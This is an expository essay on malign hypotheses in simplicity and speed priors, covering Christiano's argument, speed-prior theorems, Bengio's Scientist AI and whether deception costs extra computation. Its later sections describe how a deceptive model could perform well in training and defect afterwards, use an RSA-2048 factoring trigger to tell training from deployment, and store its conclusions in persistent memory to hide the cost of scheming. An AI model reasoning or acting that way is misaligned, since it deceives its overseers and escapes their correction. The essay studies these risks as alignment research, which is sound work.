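# Speed priors, minimal circuits and restricted hypothesis classes as defenses against malign hypotheses

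## Hypotheses, priors and what makes a hypothesis malign

A malign hypothesis is a candidate explanation of data in which an agent with its own goals shapes the predictions. It fits everything observed so far but may later mislead the person who relies on it, when that serves the agent. The idea comes from AI safety research. In 2016, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that a well-known ideal of learning would give such hypotheses (called "daemons" in older posts) a good deal of weight. Speed priors, minimal circuits and restricted hypothesis classes are proposals for limiting that weight. Each changes either which explanations a learner may consider or how much weight it gives them before any data arrive.

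### Weighing hypotheses

A program that predicts what a typist will type next has a hypothesis class, which is the set of explanations of her typing that the predictor can choose among or average over. Each hypothesis has a prior, its weight before the predictor sees any data, and a likelihood, the probability it gave to the data that arrived. Bayes' rule multiplies the two for each hypothesis and rescales the products so that they add up to one. The result is the hypothesis's posterior, its weight after the predictor sees the data.

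Suppose the typist signs every message with either "thanks" or "regards", and the class contains only two hypotheses. Under the coin hypothesis, the two sign-offs are equally likely. Under the habit hypothesis, she writes "thanks" nine times out of ten. The habit hypothesis takes longer to describe, say 12 bits instead of 10, because its description has to state a fraction. A prior that halves the weight for every extra bit then gives the coin hypothesis 80 percent and the habit hypothesis 20 percent.

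Ten messages arrive, nine with "thanks" and one with "regards". The coin hypothesis assigns that exact sequence a probability of (1/2)^10, or about 0.001. The habit hypothesis assigns it 0.9^9 × 0.1, or about 0.039, which is about forty times as high. Since the habit hypothesis started with a quarter of the coin hypothesis's prior, it is now about ten times as probable, with a posterior of about 91 percent. The predictor still includes the coin hypothesis and weights each forecast by its posterior, so the probability it gives to another "thanks" is 0.91 × 0.9 + 0.09 × 0.5, or about 86 percent.

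A third hypothesis matches the habit for ten messages, then has the typist order a bank transfer from the eleventh onward. Its likelihood so far equals that of the habit, so only the prior can separate them. If the clause about the transfer adds 20 bits to the hypothesis's description, the hypothesis gets about a millionth of the habit's weight and the predictor can ignore it. Much of the debate over malign hypotheses concerns whether a misleading hypothesis needs extra bits like these to specify its misbehavior.

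### The simplicity prior

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff introduced a prior over an enormous class: all computer programs. Write the typist's messages as a string x of zeros and ones. In the notation of *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025), the prior probability of x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over every program p whose output begins with x.

Here ℓ(p) is the length of the program in bits, and all the programs run on one fixed universal machine, which can carry out any computation given the right program. No complete program for this machine is the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight of all programs from exceeding one. To find the probability that the next bit is a one, the learner divides M(x followed by a one) by M(x). Among the programs that reproduce the typist's text so far, this is the share of the weight that belongs to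 those that continue with a one.

Computable methods can approach M but cannot calculate it exactly, because no general procedure can tell which programs will ever output x. The prior also depends on the choice of machine, since a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. Any universal machine can simulate any other using a translator of fixed length, so the priors they define differ by at most a constant factor, though that factor can be very large.

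The prior's formula does not include run time. The expression 10**100 takes seven characters and the number 48317206559 takes eleven, so a program that repeats a step 10^100 times can get more weight than an otherwise identical program that repeats it about 48 billion times. No physical computer could come close to finishing the longer computation.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, an exposition of Christiano's argument, lists four programs that would all predict what a person types. The first simulates the person and their immediate surroundings. The second simulates the whole Earth. The third simulates the entire universe from the beginning of time and reads off the typing. The fourth simulates a different universe whose inhabitants have some reason to simulate ours, and outputs what the person types in their simulation.

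The local simulation may be a longer program than the cosmic one, even though it simulates less. Describing the state of a room with a living brain in it takes a vast number of bits, while the initial conditions of the universe may take few. The cosmic program loses part of this advantage because it must also specify the location of one keyboard, at one moment, in all of space and time. That takes many bits, and a program that simulates some other universe might specify the same location in fewer.

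An invented programming language shows how such a detour can produce the shortest program. In this language, every character of code outside quotation marks has to appear ten times in a row. The shortest way to write any long program is then to write a single command, "exec", with its letters repeated, and have it run ordinary Python from inside quotation marks. If the invented language had a security property that Python lacks, nearly all of its shortest programs would bypass that property.

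### The argument that this prior is malign

Christiano's argument starts from the premise that short programs can simulate whole universes. The standard illustration is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a fixed rule about their neighbors. Programmers competing to write short code have fitted it into 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern and 2 for a rule about which cell to read and when, for a total of about 16 bytes, with a reasonable range of 10 to 1,000.

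The size of the starting pattern is the least certain of these numbers. Ten live cells are enough for a pattern that grows forever, and twelve are enough for one that copies itself in a related game, but nobody has shown that intelligent life would grow out of an eight-by-eight square. Still, even 1,000 bytes is small compared with the programs that fit the data. By the same piece's estimate, the observations behind an important decision carry at least a megabyte of information, so those programs will be at least that long.

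The next premise is that agents can arise in such universes. Evolution is a fairly simple regularity and could occur in many of them. Since the prior doesn't penalize run time, the program can run for as long as evolution takes. Agents with goals tend to gather resources, so over time they would control more of their universe, perhaps including the cell that the program reads.

The argument continues that some of these agents could work out which predictions matter to someone. If they found that their physics was simple, they could infer that their universe is a short program and therefore has weight in any simplicity prior. They could then consider who uses such a prior and for what. Suppose our typist writes software, and her company runs whatever code the predictor expects her to write next. Agents who could influence that prediction could get code of their choosing run in our world.

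The agents could also choose their targets. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a version of the prior that especially favors the agents' own universe, and that one decision in a thousand is important. If the agents target only the important decisions in those universes, they multiply their weight there by between 10^9 and 10^12, which is equivalent to shortening their program by 30 to 40 bits.

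The final premise is that the agents' outputs could match the past data and deviate later. The agents simulate the typist, work out her keystrokes and write them into the cell that the program reads. The program's posterior weight grows with each correct message. When the typist reaches the piece of code that the agents care about, they write something other than what she would type.

This program seems to avoid the 20 extra bits that the bank-transfer hypothesis needs, even though it too is right for ten messages and then makes a bad prediction. The program contains some physics and a rule for reading a cell, and the agents' plan produces both the good predictions and the bad one, so the switch doesn't have to be written into the program. The program as a whole must still be about as short as the best honest program. That depends on whether locating the typist's keyboard through the agents'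 reasoning takes fewer bits than giving an honest program its explicit address.

Another objection is that the agents may lack a motive to simulate foreign universes, since doing so would use resources they could put toward things they value, even though the prior doesn't penalize computation. Christiano's side answers that the resources needed are roughly fixed while the number of universes open to influence is large, and that some civilizations would have computing power to spare. A further objection is that agents with opposed goals might cancel one another out. However, weight falls exponentially with program length, so the simplest interested universe might outweigh its rivals. A hundred equal rivals could also avoid this by each acting with a probability of 1 percent. In *response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Michael Cohen disputes a more basic step, arguing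 that agents inside a program cannot observe what it outputs.

This argument is not a proof. It is hard to refute because it needs only one simple universe with interested agents in it. But its strength depends on differences in program length that nobody knows how to calculate, and the estimate of 30 to 40 bits above rests on guesses about how civilizations in other universes behave. A reader may reasonably accept the argument's structure and still have no idea how large the effect would be.

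*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* concedes that the problem might not matter in practice because the prior is uncomputable. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, disagrees in a review of the piece. In her view, the attack requires a bias toward simple explanations, hypotheses that refer directly to the learner's observations, and enough reasoning power to work out which universes are likely to contain simulators. A practical learner could have all of these. Kosoy expects the problem to extend to neural networks and to priors that penalize run time, though she offers only an informal picture.

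### Modeling an agent, obeying one and being one

Suppose the typist is negotiating a contract and bluffing. Any good hypothesis about her has to represent an agent, because she is one. It will predict that she types "this is our final offer", and it may also imply that the offer is not final. This hypothesis is not malign. It contains a model of someone who deceives, but it predicts her words accurately.

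In a malign hypothesis, an agent controls the forecast itself. The civilization in the cellular automaton also models the typist, perhaps very well, but it chooses its output based on what it wants the predictor's user to do. One way to distinguish a malign hypothesis from an honest one is to imagine that the company switches from using the forecasts for filtering spam to using them for running code, without the typist's knowledge. An honest forecast of her typing would stay the same, but a malign one might change.

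A trained network can also be deceptive itself, with no foreign universe involved. Engineers usually adjust the numerical parameters of a neural network until it predicts the typist's messages well, rather than weighing hypotheses one by one. The resulting predictor might be a deceptive program, meaning that it is itself an agent with its own goal, predicts well during training because this serves that goal, and behaves differently once the goal calls for it.

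The difference matters for Scientist AI, a proposal by the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio for a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. Its two main parts are a theory generator and an inference network. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the generator, called the Explainer, proposes statements that might account for the data, such as "the typist is bluffing". The inference network, called the Predictor, takes a question and some context and estimates the posterior probability of an answer, either directly or by averaging over the Explainer's proposals. The target is a posterior over causal models, which state how each variable arises from its direct causes, and the prior can favor shorter models. The training data mark most text as something that somebody said, so "the typist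 wrote that the offer is final" counts as an observation, while "the offer is final" remains a hypothesis. Training uses a fixed dataset and never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers on the world.

Bengio and colleagues write that the exact posterior "may contain latent models of malicious agents without being one". They argue that if an explanation containing a malicious agent came to dominate, people could discover it by asking the system for its explanations. The posterior would also assign a high probability to the harm the agent would do, so a guardrail would withhold the answer. They treat a malicious process hidden in the network's weights as a separate problem. Such a process would make the Predictor deviate from the posterior, and the training objective penalizes deviations.

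The argument about explanations works only if the explanation reveals the agent. A 16-byte cellular automaton has no variable that represents its inhabitants, and if those inhabitants control the forecasts, they may also control the forecast of harm. More accurate computation does not help, because even an exact calculation of the posterior would remove the deceptive network but leave any malign hypothesis with the weight that the prior and the data give it.

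### Three kinds of defense

Penalizing computation counts against hypotheses that simulate whole universes, even if their programs are short. A speed prior gives a program less weight the longer it runs, and a search for the smallest circuit penalizes every logic gate. Under either rule, a program that must simulate a universe until a civilization appears before it can predict the first keystroke should do worse than a rough model of the typist's habits.

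Requiring theories to be written in an explicit format, such as a program or a causal graph, challenges the premise that agents can arise inside a short theory that never mentions them. A theory of the typist written as a diagram connecting her deadline, mood and instructions to her words has no obvious place for the rules of a cellular automaton. A general-purpose programming language could express those rules, so the protection depends on how narrow the format is.

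Representing modeled agents as named variables lets the theory include agents while challenging the final premise, that an agent's output can pass for a forecast. The theory then represents what the typist will type separately from what another party wants the reader to believe, and a user can ask about either one.

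## Speed priors: definitions and guarantees

How much a speed prior helps against simulated civilizations depends on its exchange rate between running time and program length. The usual rate comes from the computer scientist Leonid Levin, who measured the cost of printing a string x with a program p as

Kt-cost(p, x) = ℓ(p) + log t(p, x).

Here ℓ(p) is again the program's length in bits, and t(p, x) is the number of steps it takes to print x. The logarithm has base 2, so each doubling of the running time adds one bit to the sum ℓ(p) + log t(p, x). The sum is 13 for a 10-bit program that runs for 8 steps, and also for a 12-bit program that runs for 2.

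The logarithm makes sense if the program has to be found by trial and error. Adding one bit of length doubles the number of candidates, and doubling the running time doubles the work on each candidate, so either change doubles the search time.

### Two formal speed priors

In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber built a prior on this cost to study physics, not AI safety. He supposed that some computation generates our universe and that whoever runs it has limited resources, so universes that require a lot of computation should be rare. He concluded from this that the universe has a probability of at most 2^(−n) of lasting 2^n times as long as it has lasted so far.

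The construction starts from an algorithm called FAST, which prints every computable string in phases. In phase i, it runs each program p of at most i bits for 2^(i − ℓ(p)) steps. The 10-bit program above gets one step in phase 10, two in phase 11, four in phase 12 and eight in phase 13, where it finishes. A program first finishes in the phase whose number is its Kt cost, rounded up to a whole number.

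FAST prints any string as quickly as the string's fastest program would on its own, up to a constant factor. The factor doesn't depend on the length of the string, but for a program of n bits it can be around 2^(n+1), which is about 2 × 10^301 for a program of a thousand bits.

Schmidhuber's prior, or the FAST prior, gives phase i a weight of 2^(−i) and each program p within the phase a weight of 2^(−ℓ(p)). A random procedure produces the same probabilities. It tosses a coin until the coin comes up heads, on toss i, and then starts a computer with no program and a budget of 2^i steps. Whenever the computer requests the next bit of its program, the procedure tosses the coin to choose the bit and halves the budget. It stops when the steps run out. The prior probability of x is the probability that the output begins with x.

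The game needs a starting budget of at least 2^13 to produce the 10-bit program and let it finish, since ten halvings of 2^13 leave 8 steps. The chance of getting a budget that large is 2^(−12), and the chance of tossing the right ten bits is 2^(−10), so the program contributes 2^(−22). Each extra bit makes the program harder to guess and also halves the time left to run it.

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proved that this holds in general. Up to a constant factor, the FAST prior is

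S_Fast(x) = Σ 2^(−2ℓ(p)) / t(p, x), summed over every program p that prints x.

They also proposed a variant that uses the Kt cost directly, which can be called the Kt prior:

S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)) / t(p, x), over the same programs.

In the Kt prior, one doubling of the running time counts as much as one bit of program length. In the FAST prior it counts as much as half a bit, so the penalty on time is half as strong relative to length. (This exchange rate is the time penalty strength λ, which a designer could set to other values.)

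The difference can reverse the ranking of two programs. Suppose programs A and B both reproduce the typist's messages so far. Program A models her habits. It is 1,000 bits long and takes 2^20 (about a million) steps. Program B simulates a small world whose inhabitants work out her messages. It is only 980 bits long but takes 2^50 steps, about a billion times as many.

| Prior | Weight of A | Weight of B | Outcome |
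|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity prior | 2^(−1000) | 2^(−980) | B ahead by 2^20, about a million |
| FAST prior | 2^(−2020) | 2^(−2010) | B ahead by 2^10, about a thousand |
| Kt prior | 2^(−1020) | 2^(−1030) | A ahead by 2^10, about a thousand |

The FAST prior narrows B's lead but still ranks it first. A speed prior does not necessarily assign more weight to the faster of two programs.

### Bounds on slow computations

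Schmidhuber wanted hard-to-compute strings to be rare, and they are under both priors. Under the Kt prior, the strings that no program can print within t steps have a total weight of at most 1/t, counting a string and its continuations only once. Filan and colleagues prove this by noting that any program p that prints such a string needs more than t steps, so its weight is below 2^(−ℓ(p))/t, and the terms 2^(−ℓ(p)) add up to at most one.

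This theorem gives little protection against malign hypotheses. It applies to strings that every program prints slowly, but program B prints the typist's real messages, which program A can print quickly. The bound is also too loose to rule out slow programs outweighing the honest program A. With t = 2^50, it allows them a total weight of 2^(−50), while A's weight is only 2^(−1020).

Another theorem, which holds for both priors, comes closer to what a defense needs. Suppose some program prints the first n bits of the data in f(n) steps. Then programs whose running time grows faster than f contribute a vanishing share of the prior probability as n increases. If honest prediction takes a fixed number of steps per keystroke, a simulation that needs more and more steps for each keystroke will eventually contribute almost nothing to that probability.

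The theorem does not apply to programs that are slower by only a constant factor or slow only at the start. For example, a program might simulate a civilization that takes 2^50 steps to evolve and then needs ten steps per bit, the same as an honest model. After 1,000 bits of data, the initial delay lowers the program's weight under the Kt prior by about 37 bits relative to the honest model. After 2^50 bits, or about 140 terabytes, the difference is a small fraction of one bit. Both priors divide a program's weight by its total running time, so the time spent evolving a civilization matters less the longer the predictor runs.

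Even so, it is important that the definition counts these early steps. If a prior penalized only the time a finished model takes to run, and not the time needed to construct it, a short program could compute billions of predictions in advance, store them in a lookup table and output the table as a very fast model.

### Guarantees about prediction errors

A speed prior is useful only if it still learns. For the Kt prior, Filan and colleagues compare the learner with an ideal predictor that knows the true process behind the data. Each guess brings a loss between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a wrong bit and 0 for a right one. If L is the expected total loss of the ideal predictor, the learner's expected total exceeds L by at most

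2D + 2√(L × D).

D measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much less probability the prior gives to the data than the true process does. It grows no faster than the logarithm of n, the number of bits seen, because the time penalty divides a program's weight by its running time. If that time grows like a power of n, its logarithm grows like the logarithm of n.

The theorem assumes that the true process is "estimable in polynomial time", meaning that some procedure can compute the probability of any n-bit string, to within a constant factor, in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. The coin and habit hypotheses about the typist's sign-offs easily meet this condition, but nobody knows whether a process that includes a human brain does.

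When the data contain no randomness, the ideal predictor makes no mistakes, so the bound shrinks to 2D. If program A generates every message exactly, the Kt prior gives the data a probability of at least 2^(−1020), so a predictor using that prior gets at most about 1,414 bits wrong. The same calculation for the FAST prior gives a bound of about 2,800.

The FAST prior has no comparable proven guarantee for random data. A program that prints a thousand fair coin tosses generally needs about a thousand bits to store them. The true process gives the sequence a probability of 2^(−1000), but the FAST prior counts program length twice and gives it roughly 2^(−2000). This shortfall grows with every toss, so the same method of proof yields no useful guarantee. Filan and colleagues suspect, but did not prove, that the guarantee itself fails here.

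In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber (2003) avoids the problem by assuming that a deterministic machine generates all the data. Apparent randomness would then come from a pseudorandom generator, a short procedure whose output only looks random. He argues that under this assumption the FAST prior predicts almost as well as possible, even if the machine is somewhat inefficient or differs from the learner's own. The assumption may suit a theory of the universe, but a practical model of a typist has to treat some of her choices as random, because its data won't be enough to identify the generator.

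There is therefore a stronger case that the Kt prior is a good learner. But the error bound limits only how many bits the predictor gets wrong, not when the errors occur or how much harm they do. Program A's bound allows up to 1,414 wrong bits, and the agents in program B might need only a few dozen, placed in the one piece of code that the company runs unchecked. The theorem also caps the loss from any single bit at 1, so a typing error and a security hole count the same.

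The learner has some protection, because a program that predicts a bit with certainty and is wrong loses all its weight, so the agents in that program can deviate only once. However, other programs with other agents may have made the same correct predictions up to that point, and they keep their weight. A guarantee that deviations will eventually stop is not much help if the first one is a disaster.

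### The cost of computing the priors

The simplicity prior is uncomputable, and speed priors were partly an attempt to fix that. They are computable, but extremely slow to compute. Filan and colleagues' method takes a number of steps exponential in n to approximate the FAST prior of an n-bit string to any chosen accuracy. Their method for the Kt prior takes doubly exponential time, meaning the exponent itself grows exponentially.

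Both methods run FAST phase by phase and add up the contributions until the remainder is small enough to ignore. For the FAST prior, the weight left over after k phases is at most 2^(−k). For the Kt prior, there can be 2^(k+1) programs of k + 1 bits, each with a weight of 2^(−(k+1)) divided by a running time that may be as short as k + 1 steps. Together these programs can hold a weight of 1/(k + 1), so the calculation needs vastly more phases.

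Neither the Kt prior nor the FAST prior can be approximated in polynomial time in general. Suppose a polynomial-time approximation of the Kt prior existed. We could then build a sequence by choosing, at each step, the bit to which the approximation assigns the lower probability. This sequence would be quick to compute, so by the theorem on prediction errors, the predictor would make few mistakes on it. But the predictor would be wrong at every step, which is a contradiction. A similar argument rules out a polynomial-time approximation of the FAST prior.

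Both priors take less time to approximate when the data are easy. If some program prints the sequence in polynomial time, the FAST prior can be approximated along that sequence in polynomial time, and the Kt prior in exponential time. The Kt prior has a guarantee for random data but is impractical even on sequences it predicts well. The FAST prior takes less time on easy sequences but has a guarantee only for deterministic ones.

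### How far a logarithmic penalty reaches

The Kt prior penalizes a running time of 2^100 steps by 100 bits. That is about 10^30 steps, more than a billion computers, each running a billion steps per second, could finish in 30,000 years. The program from the previous section that repeats a step 10^100 times gets a penalty of about 332 bits for its running time. The FAST prior penalizes these two running times only as much as 50 and 166 extra bits of program length.

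Differences in program length can easily be larger. An honest model that needs 1,000 more bits than a civilization's program gets less weight under the Kt prior, even if the civilization's program takes 2^900 times as long to run. If agents could gain 30 to 40 bits by choosing their targets, as *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* guesses, that would offset a billion to a trillion times more computation under the Kt prior, and the square of those numbers under the FAST prior.

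The penalty can still work. Program B was only 20 bits shorter, so 30 extra doublings of running time were enough to put it behind. The penalty works where honest and malign programs have nearly equal lengths. Because nobody can compute those lengths for real data, it is unknown how often that happens.

A steeper penalty could rule out long simulations more firmly, and measuring a hypothesis by the number of logic gates in a circuit would penalize computation in a different way. With a logarithmic penalty, the defense has to work against agents who don't need much computation.

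### Agents in computationally cheap universes

The argument that the simplicity prior is malign concerns universes with short descriptions. Under a speed prior, the dangerous universes would have short descriptions and also take little computation to run. Intelligent life would appear in them early, little computation would go to simulating empty space, and the inhabitants could build computers nearly as fast as the machine that runs their universe.

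Such agents could exploit the fact that fast models of a complicated world tend to be long. Suppose the laws of physics take 1,000 bits to state, while a quick and accurate approximation of the typist takes 100,000 bits because it includes thousands of shortcuts. A program that contains a scientist could be much shorter than the approximation, since the scientist can work out the physics and then derive the shortcuts. If that program were shorter than 10,000 bits, the scientist could spend 2^90,000 steps on this research and the program would still get more weight than the approximation under the Kt prior.

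One reply is that a search procedure without goals could replace the scientist. A short program might state the laws of physics and then search for the fastest approximation that fits them. If that procedure is as short and fast as the scientist, the honest hypothesis is not at a disadvantage. Christiano and those who agree with him doubt that the best search procedures will avoid goal-directed reasoning, since a scientist who chooses what to investigate should usually do better than a blind search. Neither side has produced a procedure and shown that it outperforms the alternative.

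Another objection is that a civilization inside a simulated world computes through layers of simulated physics, which should make it much slower than a program that runs the prediction directly. Schmidhuber gives some reason to doubt that the slowdown is always severe. If computing a universe's first n time steps takes a number of steps proportional to n, observers inside it could run FAST themselves and be slower than the original by only a constant factor. Under a logarithmic penalty, even a million-fold slowdown adds only about 20 bits.

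The agents might also avoid the slowdown. A program could contain an agent written directly in the machine's own language, with no evolution or simulated physics. Or the simulated universe could have a flaw that lets its inhabitants write new code and pass it to the underlying machine. Whether this second route works depends on whether the reference machine can run newly written code at full speed or can only interpret it slowly. A designer might choose a slower machine as a precaution, but this would also slow benign programs that write and run their own code.

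All these strategies require the agents to know what the predictor will do with their output. The blogger nostalgebraist doubts that they could, in a question listed in *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index of the debate on the online forum LessWrong. Agents inside a program can affect the simplicity prior, but since no program can compute it, they cannot work out exactly what effect they want to have. People who need a usable predictor would choose one that favors fast programs. The agents could reason about such a predictor, but it would give little weight to a slow universe full of irrelevant galaxies.

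A universe that takes little computation to simulate avoids the second half of this dilemma but raises another difficulty. Its agents might simulate our world to find out what the predictor does. That simulation includes the predictor, which runs the agents' universe as one of its hypotheses, and that universe includes the simulation again. Each layer runs more slowly than the one around it, so by the time the simulation reached the moment when the predictor reads the agents' output, that moment would already have passed for the agents.

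More generally, the objection is that a candidate in a search cannot easily steer the whole search. If one program could model the search well enough to steer it, the predictor could discard the others and use only that one.

Defenders of Christiano's argument reply that agents can understand a system well enough to influence it without being able to run it. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess which credentials the government trusts and where the other nine are weak, and use this to win influence, without building a copy of the government and its other advisers. Similarly, some chess programs choose strong moves by assuming that both players will move at random after a certain point, which is false but often accurate enough.

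The results on computation time make this reply more plausible for speed priors. Computing the prior directly means running an exponential number of programs, most of them useless, while a single good hypothesis may run in polynomial time. Agents in that hypothesis could never do the whole calculation, but they could notice that a short, fast program generates their own universe, infer that it has a high weight, and predict the typist from her past messages.

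The expert analogy leaves out that the other nine advisers can scheme too, so each has to anticipate the rest. If the agents use a rough model of the predictor, that model contains an even rougher model of the agents, and so on. The errors may shrink with each layer, as they seem to in chess, or they may accumulate until the agents can't usefully estimate their own influence. No formal model shows which would happen.

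The defenders accept that if a predictor already made the best possible use of its computing power, no agent inside it could predict better than the other hypotheses with the same resources. The agents have an advantage only if the predictor is less efficient than they are. A learner that weighs programs by running all of them, as FAST does, is about as inefficient as a working algorithm can be.

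## Whether deception costs extra computation

A time penalty can favor honest programs only if deceptive ones take longer to run. The usual reason to expect longer running times is that a deceptive program has more to work out than an honest one, which only has to predict. Predicting a typist's messages is not part of the deceptive program's own goal, so it has to reason that good predictions will serve that goal, or check whether it is still in training and act accordingly. *Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!*, a post from July 2022, concludes that training which penalizes computation should select deceptive programs less often.

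Deception takes people extra mental work too. In the 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that an innocent person can describe the night of a murder from memory, while the murderer has to invent details and keep them consistent. Carlsmith adds that people often deceive one another successfully, so the extra work can't be prohibitive.

### Three programs compared

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) makes the premise precise by writing out three programs. Suppose the typist's company trains a predictor to write code and rewards code that works. All three programs contain the same planner, which takes a goal and searches for actions that achieve it. They also contain the information that training will end and that a wider world exists.

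The fast honest program stores a goal close to the one that training rewards, "write code that works", and hands it to the planner.

The simple deceptive program stores the simplest goal available, perhaps "make copies of yourself". On every task, it reasons that it could make more copies after release, that the company will release it only if it does well in training, and that doing well here means writing working code. It then writes the code.

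The fast deceptive program stores both goals and a test for whether training is over. One possible test is whether anyone has shown it the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. Trainers cannot fake this signal unless they can factor the number.

To illustrate how the programs rank, suppose that "write code that works" takes 200 bits to store, the copying goal takes 20 and the test takes 50. Suppose also that working out what training rewards takes 50,000 steps and running the test takes 1,000.

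| Program | What it stores besides the planner | Added length | Added time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast honest | Training goal | 200 bits | None |
| Simple deceptive | Its own goal | 20 bits | 50,000 steps |
| Fast deceptive | Both goals and the test | 270 bits | 1,000 steps |

The fast deceptive program is longer and slower than the honest one, so it gets less weight under any prior that penalizes length, time or both. The simple deceptive program is the shortest and slowest of the three, so whether it gets more weight than the honest program depends on the strength of the time penalty, λ.

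These comparisons cover only what the prior favors. A network could also pick up a bad goal early in training, before it understands its situation, and start hiding that goal later, a possibility the post does not rule out.

The 50,000 steps is the most doubtful number in the table. A program that writes code for people has to understand what they want anyway, so a deceptive program might need almost no extra steps to work that out. When a reader raised this in the comments, the post's author replied that an honest program could use the same understanding to save space, storing "find out what these people want and do it" instead of 200 bits describing good code. That is shorter than "make copies of yourself, and for that reason find out what these people want and do it". The reader eventually agreed that the deceptive program must be either slower or more complex. But it now needs only one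 more goal and one more inference than the honest program, and even that comparison assumes that wanting to do what people want is about as easy to encode as wanting copies.

Another reader doubted that training produces a planner with interchangeable goals, and suggested that skills and goals may develop together as a single set of habits. The author answered that this would strengthen the argument, because a goal made of many habits takes more space. That seems right for the fast deceptive program, which would have to store two such sets. It is less clear for the simple deceptive program, whose whole advantage comes from a goal that takes almost no space.

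An honest program in this sense can also be dangerous. If people train an agent to guard diamonds and judge it by camera footage, it may learn to optimize what the cameras show and tamper with them once it can. It pursues one goal throughout and never has to pretend, so it needs no extra computation. The post's author accepted that the argument does not apply to this case.

### Demski's trade-off between searching and storing

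The comparison above assumes that the winning program contains a planner. The alignment researcher Abram Demski questioned this in *Exorcizing the Speed Prior?*, using the Kt prior, which penalizes each doubling of running time by one bit. If a program could contain the answer that a planner would find, a time penalty might remove the need for planners.

If a task's answer is a 40-bit key to a locked file, storing the key adds 40 bits to a program. Trying every key takes about 2^40 steps, which the prior also penalizes by 40 bits. A program with 15 bits of hints has only 2^25 keys left to try, so its total penalty is still 15 + 25 = 40 bits. Demski assumes that all intelligence works this way, either by brute force or with built-in knowledge that halves the search for every bit. Under that assumption, the penalty for an agent that searches for the answer is at least the length of the answer,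 so the agent can never outweigh a program that just contains the answer.

Demski calls the argument "very fake" and doubts its central assumption. A reader supplied a counterexample from school algebra, a system of 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns where each unknown is 0 or 1 and only whether each sum is odd or even matters. Trying every combination takes up to 2^1000 steps, and storing the solution takes 1,000 bits. Gaussian elimination uses one equation to remove an unknown from all the others, then repeats the process. It needs roughly a billion steps, which add about 30 bits to the program's penalty, and the same short procedure works for any number of unknowns. Even if the procedure takes 500 bits to write down, the total is about 530 bits, well below the 1,000 needed to store the solution.

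The trade-off also fails for brute force when a program faces many separate tasks, because the lengths of the stored answers add up while the time penalty grows only with the logarithm of the total time. For example, a thousand unrelated 40-bit keys take 40,000 bits to store. A program that can test each key separately finds them all in about 1,000 × 2^40 steps, and the logarithm of that number is about 50.

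The reader who proposed the algebra example thought Demski's assumption more plausible for NP-hard problems, which no known method always solves quickly. But if intelligence consisted of solving such problems, every intelligent agent would need an enormous description, which the reader found unlikely.

Human beings are another difficult case. Demski suggests that people can think without brute force because evolution stored a great deal of advice in their genes. Another commenter estimated that the genome holds about 4 billion bits and that all the neural activity in human history amounts to about 10^36 steps, which is worth only 120 bits more. Yet people have produced far more than 4 billion bits of text that random choice could not have produced. Someone replied that the genes might encode a short learning procedure from which most of the rest follows. That may well be true, but the bit-for-bit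 trade-off rules out such a shortcut.

The Gaussian elimination example implies that the Kt prior can favor general problem-solvers, including programs that learn while they run, over stored answers. It doesn't show that the prior favors deceptive programs, because Gaussian elimination has no goals. Among general problem-solvers, whether a time penalty favors honest programs over deceptive ones depends on how much extra computation deception takes.

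### How a deceptive program could avoid the cost

Carlsmith divides the extra reasoning into three tasks: deciding to do well in training, checking whether it is time to act, and, in some cases, sabotaging the company's work without getting caught. He expects the decision to be easy for a capable model. Checking should be harder if people keep setting traps. He compares this to choosing when to steal in a city where the police watch everyone and stage fake opportunities. Sabotage is the most demanding task, but a deceptive program can skip it and wait.

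The decision also doesn't have to take time on every task, because a program could reach the conclusion once and store it, but storing it takes up space. If the simple deceptive program stores "write code that works" next to its own goal, its added length rises from 20 bits to 220, more than the honest program's 200. Carlsmith notes that training might also fix the useful conclusion in place and discard the goal that led to it, leaving an honest program. Storing a conclusion doesn't help with the check for an opportunity, because the answer can change from one task to the next.

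Memory that lasts from one task to the next is a bigger problem for the premise. Suppose the deceptive program reasons once for 50,000 steps, saves the result to a file and reads that file in a million later tasks. The reasoning then averages 0.05 steps per task, plus the time to read the file. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* accepts that a speed prior might have no effect in this case and recommends against giving networks such memory. Carlsmith suggests that a note in memory may count as added length, much like a stored parameter. But a penalty on network size would not include a file outside the network.

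Which computation the designer penalizes also matters. *Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!* distinguishes a limit on the most computation a program can use on any task from a penalty on the average across tasks. Suppose hard coding tasks take a million steps and easy ones take 10,000. A program could use an extra 50,000 steps for scheming during every easy task and stay within a limit of a million steps. If nine tasks in ten are easy, this scheming would raise the program's average computation by 41 percent, so a penalty on the average would increase.

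The post's case for the average penalty depends partly on counting computation as misbehavior only if it doesn't contribute to good performance, which makes misbehavior wasteful by definition. The simple deceptive program's reasoning is not wasteful, because without it the program would have no motive to write working code. To save the time spent on that reasoning, training has to find another program that writes the code for a different reason. The post expresses the hope that the search space will be varied enough to contain one, and says that otherwise the fastest program that performs well might be deceptive.

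A standard language model passes every token (a word or piece of a word) through the same fixed stack of layers, so an easy token gets as much computation as a hard one. A network that uses spare layers for scheming therefore runs no longer than an honest network of the same size. It loses only the work those layers could have done on the task.

Carlsmith tries to estimate that loss. He imagines a network with 1,000 layers that can carry out fewer than 10,000 steps in sequence per input. If deciding to do well takes at least ten of those steps, it uses about 0.1 percent of the available computation. He guesses that a simpler goal saves at most a millionth of the parameters in a network with a trillion of them. The first fraction is a thousand times the second, so he concludes that the extra reasoning probably outweighs the savings from a simpler goal. However, he calls the calculation hazy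 and thinks both effects could be too small to distinguish from noise in training.

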